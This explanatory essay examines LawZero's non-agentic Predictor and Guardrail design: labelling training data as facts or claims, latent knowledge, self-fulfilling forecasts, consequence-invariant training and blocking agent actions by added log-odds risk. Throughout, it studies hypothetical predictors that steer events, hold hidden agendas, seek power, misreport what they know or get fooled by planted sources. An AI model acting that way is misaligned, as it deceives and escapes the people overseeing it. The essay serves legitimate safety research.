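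A few lines of code that always play the highest-rated move would turn an accurate classifier into a strong player. Because those lines are so easy to add, the classifier isn't harmless just because it only classifies.

Still, unlike the classifier, an agent that wanted to win would choose its ratings based on how they would be used. Suppose the code now plays the *lowest*-rated move. A classifier that has learned to rate moves accurately will give the same ratings as before, and the player will lose. An agent that wanted to win, and knew about the new rule, would give its best move the lowest rating.

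A deceptive agent is dangerous because, if people try to stop it from reaching an outcome, it changes its behaviour and reaches the outcome another way. An honest predictor's answer should depend only on the evidence about the question, even if somebody will use that answer to switch the predictor off. Predictions that change the events they describe are a complication, because how people use the answer is then part of the question. "Non-agentic" can therefore describe a testable property of a system's behaviour, whatever people call its outputs.

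In the July 2026 safety case, Bengio and colleagues offer a related test. They say a system shows a statistical signature of intention when it reliably produces an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. Winning a hundred games against strong opponents is one such outcome. Together, the classifier and the code that plays its best moves would show this signature, but the classifier would not show it if somebody used its ratings to choose moves at random.

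Neither test proves that the Predictor will pass. The chess classifier passes only because the example assumes that it learned to rate moves accurately. If its trainers had instead kept whichever version won the most games when a player followed its advice, its ratings might have become inaccurate wherever that helped the player win. How a system is trained is therefore better evidence about its agency than the form of its output. Raymond D accepts that there is a spectrum of agency and thinks LawZero's measures would probably push a system away from it, but expects them to fail once systems are far more capable than people.

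The objection is stronger against the system as a whole. The February 2025 paper describes how a user could build an agent by repeatedly asking Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answers and reporting the results. The July 2026 paper also acknowledges that a Scaffold which calls on other models may form an agentic system even if the Predictor is not agentic. Raymond D suspects that this could happen by accident, since any regular connection between an oracle's answers and events in the world might be enough.

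The Guardrail is such a connection. Its code steers events away from harm by blocking every action with a high estimated risk, so in a limited sense the combined system has a goal. But the designers chose that goal and wrote it into code they can read and change, whereas they might not be able to see a goal that emerged inside the Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the same separation, with auditable code outside the Predictor handling actions such as searching or using tools.

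## How would it learn to tell a fact from a claim?

The Predictor would learn about the world mostly from human writing, which is full of people's goals and mistakes. LawZero plans to address this through contextualization, which means marking every training record as an established fact or as something somebody said.

The method adds the source to a doubtful claim, which turns it into a true statement about who said what. In an example from Fornasiere and colleagues, "the Sun revolves around the Earth" is false, but it is true that Ptolemy wrote it. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk to other researchers, Bengio called this a "truthification pipeline" because every statement that comes out of it should be true.

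### Facts and communication acts

A program would take the text and data that companies use to train language models, turn them into statements, and sort the statements into two categories. A statement counts as a factual observation only if it is a direct measurement, the output of a program that somebody has run, or a proven result. Everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a named source said something at a certain place and time. This category includes tweets and, according to Bengio, the claims in scientific papers.

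In an example from Bengio and colleagues, "The Earth orbits the Sun" enters the data as a fact. The Flat Earth Society's website claims that the Earth is accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s², to explain why things fall. This enters the data as a record that the Society's FAQ made the claim in 2025, which is true even if the claim is false. The Predictor then has to estimate whether the Earth is accelerating upward, and it should give the idea a negligible probability because it conflicts with most of the other data.

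Treating doubtful cases as communication acts is safer. If the program labels a true statement as a mere claim, the Predictor loses some information but may recover the truth from other evidence. Labelling a false statement as a fact does more damage, because Bayes' rule gives anything in the observed data a probability of 1, which later evidence cannot lower.

### How "X is true" enters the training

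After this sorting, the Predictor would have a huge number of records showing that somebody said X, but far fewer that settle whether X is true, which is what users mostly want to know. LawZero connects the claim to its truth with latent variables, which nobody observes directly and whose probability has to be inferred. Whenever a source claims X, "X is true" becomes one of these variables.

Suppose the Predictor is learning from a record that the Flat Earth FAQ claims the Earth is accelerating upward. The Explainer proposes unobserved statements that might explain the record, such as "the authors belong to a group that shares this belief". The design also requires it to propose the claim itself, "the Earth is accelerating upward". The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and how likely the FAQ would be to make its claim if the statements were true or false. Training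 then adjusts the Predictor according to how well these estimates together predicted the record. One of the estimates is the probability that the Earth is accelerating upward, so training can adjust it even if no record in the data directly confirms or refutes that statement.

In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in May 2026, Bengio said this forces the network to assign a probability to the underlying claim.

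This is meant to keep the Predictor from treating a claim as true because it is often repeated. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet full of pages claiming that the Earth is flat. A language model trained on those pages would tend to repeat the claim, and each new page would make the problem harder to fix. A Predictor trained on contextualized records should instead learn more about the people who write such pages. Its estimate of the Earth's shape need not change much, because a group of people sharing a false belief explains the pages better than a flat Earth does, and is also consistent with the measurements.

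### Three sources, or one source three times

A small invented example shows how the Predictor should weigh claims. Suppose chemists know that about one in five compounds of a certain type has some useful property, so the prior for a new compound is 0.2. Three sources say that it has the property. Each would say so with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false, and each reached its view independently. Bayes' rule gives:

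P(true | three sources affirm) = (0.2 × 0.8³) / (0.2 × 0.8³ + 0.8 × 0.3³) ≈ 0.83

The probability rises from 0.2 to 0.40 after one source, 0.64 after two and 0.83 after three. If the second and third sources copied the first, the probability stays at 0.40.

In practice, nobody may know whether the sources copied one another. The Explainer can help by proposing "the second and third sources copied the first" as a latent statement. Suppose copying seemed as likely as not before anyone read the sources. Three independent sources would all affirm the property only 12.4% of the time, whereas one source and two copies would do so 40% of the time. Their agreement is therefore itself evidence of copying, and raises its probability from 50% to about 76%. Averaging over the two cases gives:

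0.76 × 0.40 + 0.24 × 0.83 ≈ 0.50

So although all three sources agree, the compound is only about as likely as not to have the property.

A working system would approximate this average by sampling. In about three-quarters of the samples it would treat the sources as copies and output 0.40, and in the rest it would output 0.83. It could not consider every unobserved statement that might matter, so the Explainer has to learn which few are worth proposing. These statements can also depend on one another in a chain or network. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a proof sketch, which can justify more confidence in a mathematical conjecture than the neural network's immediate guess.

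Averaging improves an answer when it includes a possibility that the quick guess left out. A network that took only the agreement into account might answer 0.83, and including the possibility of copying would correct that answer. If the Explainer never produced that possibility, the error might remain.

The Predictor is meant to treat what people say and what is true as separate questions. When three independent sources say the compound has the property, it should give a 71% chance that a fourth would agree and an 83% chance that the compound has it. A system that imitated its sources would just say that the compound has the property. If the fourth source is a company that sells the compound and would praise it either way, the Predictor could be almost certain what the company will say, but the company's statement should not change the 83%.

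LawZero expects this separation to stop the Predictor from imitating the goal-directed and deceptive behaviour in human writing. It cites Anthropic's finding that models trained on text mentioning undesirable behaviour become more likely to behave that way. A Predictor would have to explain why somebody wrote the text, and would not be rewarded for writing more of the same.

### Do networks pay attention to labels?

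Contextualization works only if a network uses the label on a record as well as the words inside it. Research on ordinary language models gives some reason to think networks can do this.

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), researchers trained a model on definitions that linked invented names, such as "qwe", to real people. Each definition carried one of two tags, one used for reliable definitions and the other for unreliable ones. When the researchers later added new definitions, the model learned more from those with the reliable tag, even though nobody had told it which tag to trust.

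This supports LawZero's plan to include sources in the data, but the model had learned which definitions helped it predict other text, and text can do that without being true. For example, one flat-Earth page helps a model predict the next one. To learn that both are wrong, a system has to connect them to evidence from outside such pages.

Another team has added context to the training data of full language models. *JT-Safe* (2025) describes labelling documents with details such as author, time, place and subject, partly so that the model could adjust its confidence to the source. *JT-SAFE-V2* (2026) extends the labels from pretraining to later stages, including reinforcement learning. These projects show that such labelling is practical, but the resulting models still generate text, and the labels do not make them estimate separately whether each claim is true.

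*Negation Neglect*, a forum post about models that fail to learn negations, raises the possibility that a model absorbs a claim as true even when the surrounding text calls it false. One reader suggested retracted scientific papers as a real case, but thought it would be hard to test because the original versions may also be in the training data. Another replied that models seldom mistake fiction for reality, so they may store the two differently. A Predictor could similarly ignore the words "the FAQ stated" and learn the claim as fact. LawZero's extra safeguard is to train it to answer a separate question, whether the claim is true, which the models in the post did not have to answer.

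### The argument for accuracy

Bengio and colleagues start from contextualization to argue that the Predictor would be accurate. If every record in the data is true, the data and a prior determine a posterior for each statement the Predictor might be asked about. The design requires a training objective that reaches its minimum only when all the Predictor's answers match these posteriors. With enough computing power, training should then bring the answers close to them.

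They are especially concerned with confident errors. They count an answer as a failure if, for instance, the Predictor gives a statement more than a 95% chance of being true when the posterior is below 90%, or less than 5% when the posterior is above 10%. They prove that, whatever margin one chooses, the share of such failures among the questions people ask approaches zero as training continues. The proof is only a few lines long because it assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on those questions, which implies that large errors, including these failures, become rare. The proof does not show that a real network would converge, and at any finite stage some unusual questions could still get overconfident answers.

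Most useful questions, such as whether a factory will have an accident next year, have no certain answer. Bengio and colleagues turn these into questions about the posterior probability. "The posterior probability of an accident is below 1%" is either true or false once the data and the prior are fixed, even if nobody can say whether an accident will happen. A system could therefore learn to give ranges that allow for its own error. If its estimates are usually within 0.2 percentage points of the posterior, an estimate of 0.7% would be good evidence that the posterior is below 1%.

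### Two premises that nobody has tested

One objection is that outside mathematics and science, almost all the training data would be claims. The Predictor might learn to handle factual wording for measurements and proofs but fail on questions about history or a person's motives. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer must propose "X is true" for every claim, so the Predictor would be trained on factual wording in every subject. This ensures that the Predictor produces a probability, but whether that probability is any good depends on two premises.

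One premise is that the best explanations of the data will usually involve facts about the world, not only what people have said. Bengio and colleagues argue that people's beliefs mostly have causes in the world. The fact that a compound has some property can explain thousands of papers, patents and product labels at once, whereas a theory made up only of statements has to account for each separately. Facts also constrain one another, so two contradictory claims cannot both be true, even if the records of who made them are both accurate.

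The premise can hold even if most claims are false, because the facts in question include beliefs and motives. For example, a shared false belief can be the best explanation of what flat-Earthers write. The premise is harder to apply where sources agree and there is little other evidence. If a hundred old herbals recommend the same plant for fever, the plant may work or the writers may have copied a tradition. Both explanations could fit the records, so an honest Predictor should be unsure, and its answer would depend heavily on its prior and on what it had learned elsewhere about herbals.

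The other premise is that factual wording keeps its intended meaning. "The compound has the property" must be about the compound, not about something that usually goes along with it, such as what well-informed people would say.

Claims alone cannot guarantee this. In the compound example, sources affirm the property 80% of the time when it is present and 30% of the time when it is absent. Suppose the network takes "true" to mean that the compound lacks the property. If it also swaps the two rates and changes the prior from 0.2 to 0.8, it will predict the sources' statements exactly as well as before, so the records about this compound give it no reason to prefer the right meaning.

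Bengio and colleagues expect the network to learn the ordinary sense of factual wording from the rest of the data. The same words also appear in measurements, translations, paraphrases and contradictions, and a network that used them in an odd sense would have to do so consistently across all of these. That should make the odd sense more complicated to learn than the ordinary one. They add that existing language models understand language well, but accept that this does not guarantee that factual wording refers to the right thing.

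The argument seems strong against a complete reversal of meaning, which would clash with measurements almost everywhere. It is weaker against confusion between "X is true" and "experts would say X", because these agree on nearly everything that people can check. When asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio chose the possibility that the meaning of latent variables drifts, which he had arguments against but could not completely rule out. He and his co-authors call for tests of both premises in any system that LawZero builds.

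### What the design leaves unfinished

Bengio and colleagues list what contextualization must achieve but do not provide a finished algorithm for it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host suggested using existing language models to label who said what, when and where. The same models could extract a conservative set of facts that 99.9% of people would agree on, with some human oversight. Bengio replied that this was "exactly the plan" for an early version.

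Near-universal agreement is a looser standard than measurement, execution or proof. It might be good enough for a prototype, but in some periods nearly everybody would have agreed that the Sun revolves around the Earth. Using language models to label the data could also introduce their mistakes into the new system.

Contextualization is also a reason LawZero aims to train a model from scratch in the long term, since a pretrained language model has already learned from text that mixes facts and claims. According to Bengio, the mathematical guarantees require training from scratch, which is expensive, and would not cover an existing model retrained on contextualized data.

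### Somebody has to decide what counts as a fact

The line between a fact and a claim is hard to draw, even in LawZero's own examples. "The Earth orbits the Sun" is as secure as any scientific conclusion, but it is not a measurement, a program's output or a mathematical proof. LawZero also lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement. Yet the safety case treats scientific theories that people communicate as communication acts, so that the Predictor does not have to accept the current consensus. Under that rule, the link between smoking and cancer would enter the data as something researchers have concluded, and the Predictor would have to infer the link from the studies.

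Even measurements usually reach a dataset through people. Another of LawZero's examples of a fact is the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024, which somebody had to record, average and publish. Bengio and colleagues accept that some labels will be wrong, and recommend checking for suspicious data and abstaining more often in safety-critical uses. These measures would help with isolated mistakes, but a mistaken policy, such as accepting everything from one agency as fact, would be harder to notice because its errors could all be consistent with one another.

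People who want to mislead the system would also target the labels. When an audience member raised this at his talk, Bengio answered that a planted web page would show only that somebody had written it, and that LawZero would need to secure its data collection. This helps against crude attempts, but an attacker could invent sources that look independent. In the compound example, ten such sources would raise the probability from 20% to more than 99.9%. The Predictor would have to account for the possibility that they had a common author. The formal argument does not cover data chosen to manipulate the Predictor.

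Outsiders could check these decisions if there were a public rule for what counts as fact and a record of who applied it. A narrow rule seems safer. The Predictor should be able to work out from thousands of attributed studies that smoking causes cancer, without being given that as a fact. If it can't, LawZero would want to know before relying on it for anything harder.

### Moral claims

Contested moral claims raise a different problem, because people disagree about whether they can be true or false at all. Bengio and colleagues avoid taking sides by recording in the data that a particular person made the claim. Whether someone said that torture is wrong is a factual question, whatever one thinks of the claim itself.

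The Explainer must propose "X is true" for every claim about the world, so somebody has to decide whether "torture is wrong" is such a claim or an expression of the speaker's attitude. If the sentence gets a truth variable, the Predictor will produce a probability for it, and users may mistake that number for an authoritative moral judgment. Bengio and colleagues say that nothing guarantees that the Predictor would converge to the moral truth, if there is one, and they limit their accuracy argument to claims that are definitely true or false.

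This matters less if people ask the Predictor whether an action would break a stated principle, or how many people would object to it. The Predictor could estimate either without judging whether the principle is correct. LawZero says the Predictor would not care about moral principles. Humans would have to choose the principles, including what counts as harm.

### Knowledge that the model does not report

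An AI system might know something but answer like a person who does not. The problem of training a system to report what it knows is called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. It is hardest when the system knows more than its developers, because they cannot check its answers.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that answers questions about weather reports. The developers can check its answers about temperature, rainfall and wind speed, which the reports contain, but they have no measurements of sunshine. An honest system would give its best estimate of whether the sun was shining. Another system might give whatever answer the developers would judge to be true. As long as the developers judge correctly, the two systems give the same answers to every question that can be checked, so feedback cannot favour the honest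 one.

They prove that no training method based only on feedback about a system's behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. They say their results also apply to systems that are not agents, and name Scientist AI as an example. Ward is also a co-author of LawZero's safety case.

Bengio and colleagues say their design only partly mitigates the problem. A user can ask "is X true?" instead of "what would a person say about X?", and the Explainer must state its reasons in ordinary language. The Predictor assigns each reason a probability, and training penalizes probabilities that are inconsistent with one another. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio contrasted this with the usual version of the problem, in which a network's internal variables have no names and nobody knows where to look for its beliefs.

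Bengio also argues that a partial solution may be enough for safety. Suppose the system can answer "true", "false" or "unknown". It might say "unknown" about something it has worked out, but with enough data and computing power its confident answers should be reliable. People could then treat every "unknown" as a reason for caution.

This works only if factual wording has kept its meaning. The Predictor might detect from raw measurements that a compound is toxic while every chemist believes it is safe. If "the compound is safe" has come to mean "chemists would say the compound is safe" to the Predictor, it will confidently answer "true", and nobody will see a reason for caution. The Predictor needs a good model of what chemists say anyway, because most of its data consists of such statements, so this meaning might be easy to learn.

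The impossibility theorem rules out certainty, but it does not show that this will happen. It covers training methods that do not favour one equally capable system over another. LawZero's objective is supposed to favour one, because only the true posterior would minimize it, including for statements that nobody has observed. But nobody can calculate that posterior exactly, so training would have to rely on how well the Predictor's answers explain the records and fit together. Whether that is enough to favour the honest system is an open question.

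Some knowledge might also be impossible to put into words. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network could hold beliefs that never appear in the Explainer's statements, and that a hidden process could in principle use them to distort answers about safety. Their safety argument relies on the claims that serious harm would take many coordinated wrong answers and that nothing in the training would reward the Predictor for coordinating them, so it does not assume that they have solved this problem.

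## Why would a predictor not try to shape what it predicts?

A forecaster who can influence an event can be right about it either by working out what will happen or by making the forecast come true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup who predicts that Brazil will lose, then throws the game. The Predictor's answers could also affect the events it is asked about.

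Rewarding a forecaster for accuracy can encourage it to influence the outcome. Suppose depositors read a forecast about their bank, and the bank's risk of failure is 30% plus half of whatever figure the forecaster publishes. A forecast of 60% is then exactly right, because publishing it makes the risk 60%. Suppose also that the forecaster's penalty is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. This standard penalty encourages honesty as long as forecasts have no influence. Here, the honest forecast of 60% has an average penalty of 0.24, while a forecast of 100% raises the risk to 80% and has an average penalty of only 0.20. The forecaster therefore does best by publishing 100%, which makes failure more likely and also overstates the risk.

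The problem extends beyond the invented bank example. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that every scoring rule of this type sometimes gives a dishonest forecast a better score than an honest one. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

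The incentive also favours outcomes that are easy to predict. Hudson mentions an extreme case in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2025): "a dead human is more predictable than a live one". In their February 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues warned against an AI that maximizes the long-term accuracy of its predictions, since it could improve that accuracy by making the world more predictable.

### The rule for training

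LawZero's answer is consequence-invariance, the requirement that training never favours a Predictor because of what its answers would bring about. In the July 2026 safety case, Bengio and colleagues apply this to the score that training optimizes, the updates to the network, and the choice of which saved version to keep. None of these may favour or penalize a Predictor for the effects of its answers, whether actual, predicted or desired.

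The main safeguard is that the training dataset is fixed. Training scores the Predictor on how well it explains records that people collected before the run began, and nothing its answers might cause later can change those records.

The Predictor still has to learn about consequences, because a guardrail must foresee harm to prevent it. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor would estimate how likely the patch is to repair the flaw, interrupt an essential service or open a new security hole. Training would favour accurate estimates of these effects, but causing an interruption would not improve the Predictor's score.

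Bengio and colleagues suggest one way to separate prediction from influence in the training software. One part of the objective would teach the Predictor how the world works from past records, and another would apply that knowledge to questions about the future. Corrections from the second part could not change the first. Otherwise, training might favour a belief about how banks work because of the effects of the resulting forecasts.

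The design also treats publishing a forecast as an action rather than as evidence. If depositors learn that a reliable forecaster has published a high risk estimate for their bank, they have reason to think the bank was already weak. If a programmer sets the published figure by hand, the figure is no evidence of the bank's earlier condition, although depositors may still panic. When predicting the effects of publishing a figure, the Predictor should therefore change its estimates of the future but not of the past. LawZero could teach it this by setting up small situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data.

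### Reshuffling the future

The rule specifies what developers should leave out of training, but not how a preference for certain outcomes would show up in a Predictor's answers. Bengio and colleagues define the absence of such a preference through symmetry. Each possible history of the world has a prior probability. A reshuffling swaps some possible futures for others without changing the past or the prior probability of any event. For example, it could swap heads and tails in tomorrow's toss of a fair coin, along with everything that depends on the result.

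A Predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every such reshuffling σ and every question it can answer,

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

where σx and σy are the statements x and y after the exchange. In the coin example, the Predictor must give heads and tails the same probability. If it gave heads 60%, it would be treating two futures differently although neither the prior nor the past distinguishes them.

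The exact posterior always has this property. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of y given x is the prior probability that x, y and the data are all true, divided by the prior probability that x and the data are true. The data lie in the past, so the reshuffling leaves them alone. It also preserves prior probabilities, so neither half of the fraction changes:

P(σy | σx, data) = P(σx, σy, data) / P(σx, data) = P(x, y, data) / P(x, data) = P(y | x, data)

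A network at the start of training will almost certainly lack this property, because its random errors favour some futures over others. Bengio and colleagues therefore apply the requirement to training. If two Predictors differ only by a reshuffling, training must give them the same score and update them in the same way. An objective that rewarded bringing about heads would break this requirement by scoring a Predictor that brings about heads above an equally accurate mirror image that brings about tails.

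### A walk that follows its forecast

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with an imaginary marker that moves along a line of whole numbers, one step left or right at a time. The Predictor publishes the chance that the next step will be to the right, and the published figure becomes the true chance, within limits of 25% and 75%. Any forecast between those limits is therefore correct. A Predictor could steer the marker towards a chosen number without publishing a wrong forecast, so checking its accuracy would not reveal the steering.

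The relevant reshuffling is a mirror image, which exchanges left and right in both the random steps and the published forecasts. It preserves the prior as long as the prior treats all possible forecasts as equally likely. At position z, invariance then requires:

Q(right | z) = 1 − Q(right | −z)

Invariance requires the forecasts at z and −z to add up to 100%. Suppose a Predictor steers towards +5 from every position. It forecasts 75% at both 2 and −2, because the target is to the right of both. But a forecast of 75% at 2 requires one of 25% at −2, so invariance rules this Predictor out.

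A Predictor can still steer the marker towards the centre. For example, one that forecasts 25% at 2 and 75% at −2 meets the requirement but keeps the marker near zero. The mirror symmetry also allows a Predictor to pull the marker towards +5 on the right half of the line and towards −5 on the left half.

The protection is stronger when the setup has more symmetry. In another version of the example, the positions form a ring, and a random draw after deployment decides where the marker starts. The prior then treats every position alike, so an invariant Predictor cannot drive the marker towards any particular position. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist and whether the Predictor's questions can express them, but they do not analyse either condition.

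This is a serious limit, because the outcomes that matter most are rarely symmetrical. For example, there may be no reshuffling that exchanges people keeping control of AI for people losing control of it. A Predictor can also be invariant without being useful, for instance by answering 50% to every question. Outsiders could hardly test for invariance by asking the Predictor questions. Bengio and colleagues have not yet worked out exactly how the formal definition relates to the plain rule about training signals, and for now the argument depends mostly on that rule.

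### Forecasts that change their own truth

Even a Predictor with no stake in the outcome needs a way to answer when its answer affects the event it is predicting. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces this problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it false. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Grunberg and Modigliani, proved that some forecasts can influence an outcome and still be right.

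A forecast q is consistent if it remains the Predictor's answer after the Predictor has taken into account the effect of publishing it:

q = Q(event | the system publishes q)

Suppose depositors stay calm if the forecast risk of a bank failing is below 50%, and otherwise rush to withdraw their money. The actual risk is 10% if they stay calm and 90% if they don't. Forecasts of 10% and 90% are then both self-fulfilling. The squared penalty averages 0.09 for each, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either, but the bank will probably survive after the first and fail after the second. A system with a hidden preference could choose between them without losing accuracy.

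The two risks could also be the other way round, perhaps because the government rescues the bank whenever the forecast is 50% or higher. A low forecast then leads to a 90% risk and a high one to a 10% risk, so no forecast is consistent. Oesterheld and colleagues note that at least one consistent forecast always exists if the risk changes continuously with the forecast, but here the risk jumps at 50%. There may also be several consistent forecasts. A bank-run example in their paper, in which the risk changes smoothly, has three, at 10%, 60% and 90%.

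Bengio and colleagues keep this choice out of the Predictor's training. The Predictor answers a separate question for each figure the system might publish, such as "how likely is the bank to fail if we publish 20%?" Each question has a single answer. The Scaffold then decides what to publish. This decision still steers events, but it follows explicit criteria that people wrote and can audit. If several forecasts are consistent, the Scaffold can choose the one with the lowest predicted harm, which for the first bank is 10%.

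If no forecast is consistent, the Scaffold can publish the one closest to the risk that results. For the bank with the swapped risks, that forecast is 50%, which triggers the rescue and lowers the risk to 10%. The forecast is wrong by 40 percentage points, but the bank probably survives.

A hospital example from Hudson shows that choosing the forecast with the smallest gap can also do harm. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it, so no forecast is consistent. A forecast of exactly 70% has the smallest gap, 20 points, but it leaves the patient without extra care. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy would also choose 70%. The Scaffold would do better to report the two risks separately and let the doctors decide. LawZero's design allows this, but someone would have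 to notice the problem and write the criteria accordingly.

### Other published remedies

In the February 2025 design, Bengio and colleagues proposed asking what would happen if nobody acted on the answer, for instance because the system deleted it immediately. For the bank, the answer would be the risk if no forecast were released, which leaves the Predictor nothing to influence. But the figure may become wrong once somebody publishes it. The probability is also undefined if the imagined situation contradicts the Predictor's data, so any answer would be consistent with training. As a fallback, Bengio and colleagues relied on the kind of check the Guardrail now makes.

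Oesterheld and colleagues looked for scoring rules that reward honesty. For yes-or-no questions where the forecast has limited influence, they found rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to a consistent one as desired. They also proved that no rule can do this for questions with three or more possible outcomes.

They had more success changing how the forecaster learns. It adjusts its forecast as though the outcome were fixed, observes how the outcome has changed, and repeats. With the first bank, a forecaster that starts at 30% moves to 10% and stays there, while one that starts at 60% moves to 90%. The starting point decides the result, so the forecaster has no incentive to favor either forecast. LawZero's Scaffold would deliberately choose between the consistent forecasts, which seems better when one of them ruins the bank.

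Randomizing can help when no single forecast is consistent. With the swapped risks, a forecaster could publish 49% half the time and 51% the other half. The bank would fail 90% of the time after a 49% forecast and 10% of the time after a 51% forecast. Overall it would fail half the time, which matches the average forecast. Perdomo proves that randomized forecasts can be calibrated in this way however sharply people react to them. He also proves that such forecasts can be perfectly calibrated while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. In the bank example, always publishing 51% would cut the failure rate from 50% to 10%, so the calibrated forecasts would be far worse for depositors.

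Hudson makes predictors compete. Each one's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of its rivals, so a predictor gains nothing by making the world easier for all of them to predict. The proof covers forecasts of what would happen under each action a decision-maker might take, and assumes that all the predictors have the same information. In a toy experiment with eight actions and eight outcomes, models trained this way did not learn to manipulate the decision-maker, and the same training reduced manipulation that models had already learned. LawZero hopes never to create an incentive to manipulate, but competition might be a useful extra safeguard if some incentive remains.

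### Could goals arise anyway?

Accuracy could itself become a goal for a predictor, and power helps with almost any goal. An AI with more computers and more control over events would make fewer mistakes. Bengio and colleagues reply that training rewards a better fit to fixed records, not reducing errors by any available means. Seizing a data centre next year would not improve the fit to last year's data. The reply is convincing as long as developers train the system only on fixed records. They might be tempted to let it publish forecasts, wait for the results and learn from its score, which would give it a reason to influence the events it forecasts.

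Training can also produce behaviour that nobody rewarded. Hudson lists several ways this could happen to a predictor. A network might learn to search for the answer with the best expected score, taking into account each answer's own effects. Or a system trained on historical data, where its answers could not change anything, might behave differently once its answers can affect events.

Bengio and colleagues cannot rule out that a predictor would try to shape what it predicts, but they give reasons to think it unlikely. In 2025 they argued that a theory of the world with a hidden agenda needs a longer description, and each extra bit halves a theory's prior probability. Ten bits of "agentic instructions" would make it 1,024 times less likely. Planning would also take computing power away from prediction. The argument about length is stronger for the theories the Predictor evaluates than for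 the network itself, because training does not directly measure how long a description the network needs.

The 2026 paper puts more weight on the errors a hidden process would have to make. A process inside the network can use the Predictor's answers to steer events only if some of them depart from the exact posterior, and the training objective penalizes those departures. The paper's bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor rests on this argument and on the point that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. However, the objective can penalize only errors on questions that training covers, which leaves some room for steering on unusual ones.

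LawZero would also have to train new versions on data that include the effects of earlier answers. If a forecast frightens a bank's depositors one year, the bank's failure may be in the next year's training data. Bengio and colleagues allow this as long as such events enter a new training run only as ordinary records. The new Predictor then gets credit for explaining the failure, including the forecast's part in it, but the old one gets none for causing it.

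This works if each version replaces the one before. But if LawZero released ten versions and built the next generation from the one with the best record, it would tend to favour versions whose forecasts had been self-fulfilling. The safety case therefore forbids choosing between versions based on the errors they make after release.

It is harder to stop developers from keeping the versions whose results they like. Suppose a company tries five Predictors as guardrails and keeps the one that lets its agents finish the most work. The company has selected for consequences, even though nobody programmed a reward for them, and it may have picked the Predictor that most underestimates harm. Hudson lists economic competition as one way that steering could arise. LawZero's rule forbids this kind of selection, but a company that licensed the technology might not follow the rule.

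The damage this could do depends on the amount of selection. Choosing one version out of five supplies only about 2.3 bits of information, and choosing one out of a thousand supplies about 10. That is far too little to build an elaborate plan, but enough to select a simple bias that some versions already have, such as rating every harm slightly too low. The effect could build up over many generations.

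Even a careful developer would face this problem after an accident. LawZero would presumably withdraw a Predictor whose answers had contributed to one. But if it then chose a replacement because no accidents followed, it would be selecting Predictors by the consequences of their answers, and might favour a version whose accidents were harder to trace. To stay within the rule, LawZero would have to add the accident to the data, train again and choose between the new versions by their accuracy on fixed records. Outsiders could verify this more easily if LawZero published its selection criteria before each run and kept the rejected versions for them to examine.

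## How would it decide whether to block an agent's action?

The Scaffold would decide whether to block an agent's action by comparing two of the Predictor's estimates. Suppose an agent that looks after a company's computers wants to open a connection through the firewall so that a supplier can send in orders. The company has named the theft of customer records as a harm to prevent. The check would go like this:

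1. The agent proposes to open the connection, and the Scaffold holds the action back.
2. The Predictor estimates how likely a theft is if the agent goes ahead.
3. The Predictor estimates how likely a theft is if the agent takes a safe default instead, such as leaving the firewall alone and asking an engineer.
4. The Scaffold compares the two estimates and blocks the action if it raises the risk by a set amount or more.

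At its launch, LawZero planned to block any action whose probability of harm was above a threshold, according to the Irish Examiner's *Computer scientist to develop 'honest' AI that will spot rogue systems*. The later safety case, from July 2026, counts only the risk an action adds compared with a default, since thieves might steal the records whatever the agent does.

### Measuring the added risk

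In the safety case, Bengio and colleagues measure added risk in log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Adapted to an agent's action, their formula is:

added risk = max(0, logit Q(harm | context, action) − logit Q(harm | context, default))

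Q is the Predictor's estimate, and the context can include a record of what has happened so far. The Scaffold blocks the action if the added risk reaches a threshold, α.

In the firewall example, suppose the risk of theft is 0.001 after the default and 0.004 after the action. The log-odds are −6.91 and −5.52, a difference of 1.39, so a threshold of 1 blocks the action. The same threshold gives these results in some other invented cases:

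| Risk after the default | Risk after the action | Added risk in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.69 | Allow |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.39 | Block |
| 1 in a billion | 4 in a billion | 1.39 | Block |
| 50% | 70% | 0.85 | Allow |

Log-odds suit rare disasters, because quadrupling a small risk can be serious even if it adds only 0.3 percentage points. But the rule is lenient when harm is already likely, and it allows the action in the last row even though that action adds 20 points. A company would probably also want a limit on the total risk, as in LawZero's original plan.

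The billion-to-one case shows the opposite problem, since few people would want to stop an agent over a risk that small. Bengio and colleagues round very small probabilities up to a floor before taking log-odds, mainly because the log-odds of zero are infinite. With a floor of one in a million, both risks in the third row become one in a million and the added risk is zero. They leave the height of the floor open. With this floor, an action that raised the risk from one in a billion to one in a million would also count as adding no risk, even though a million such actions would cause about one harm on average.

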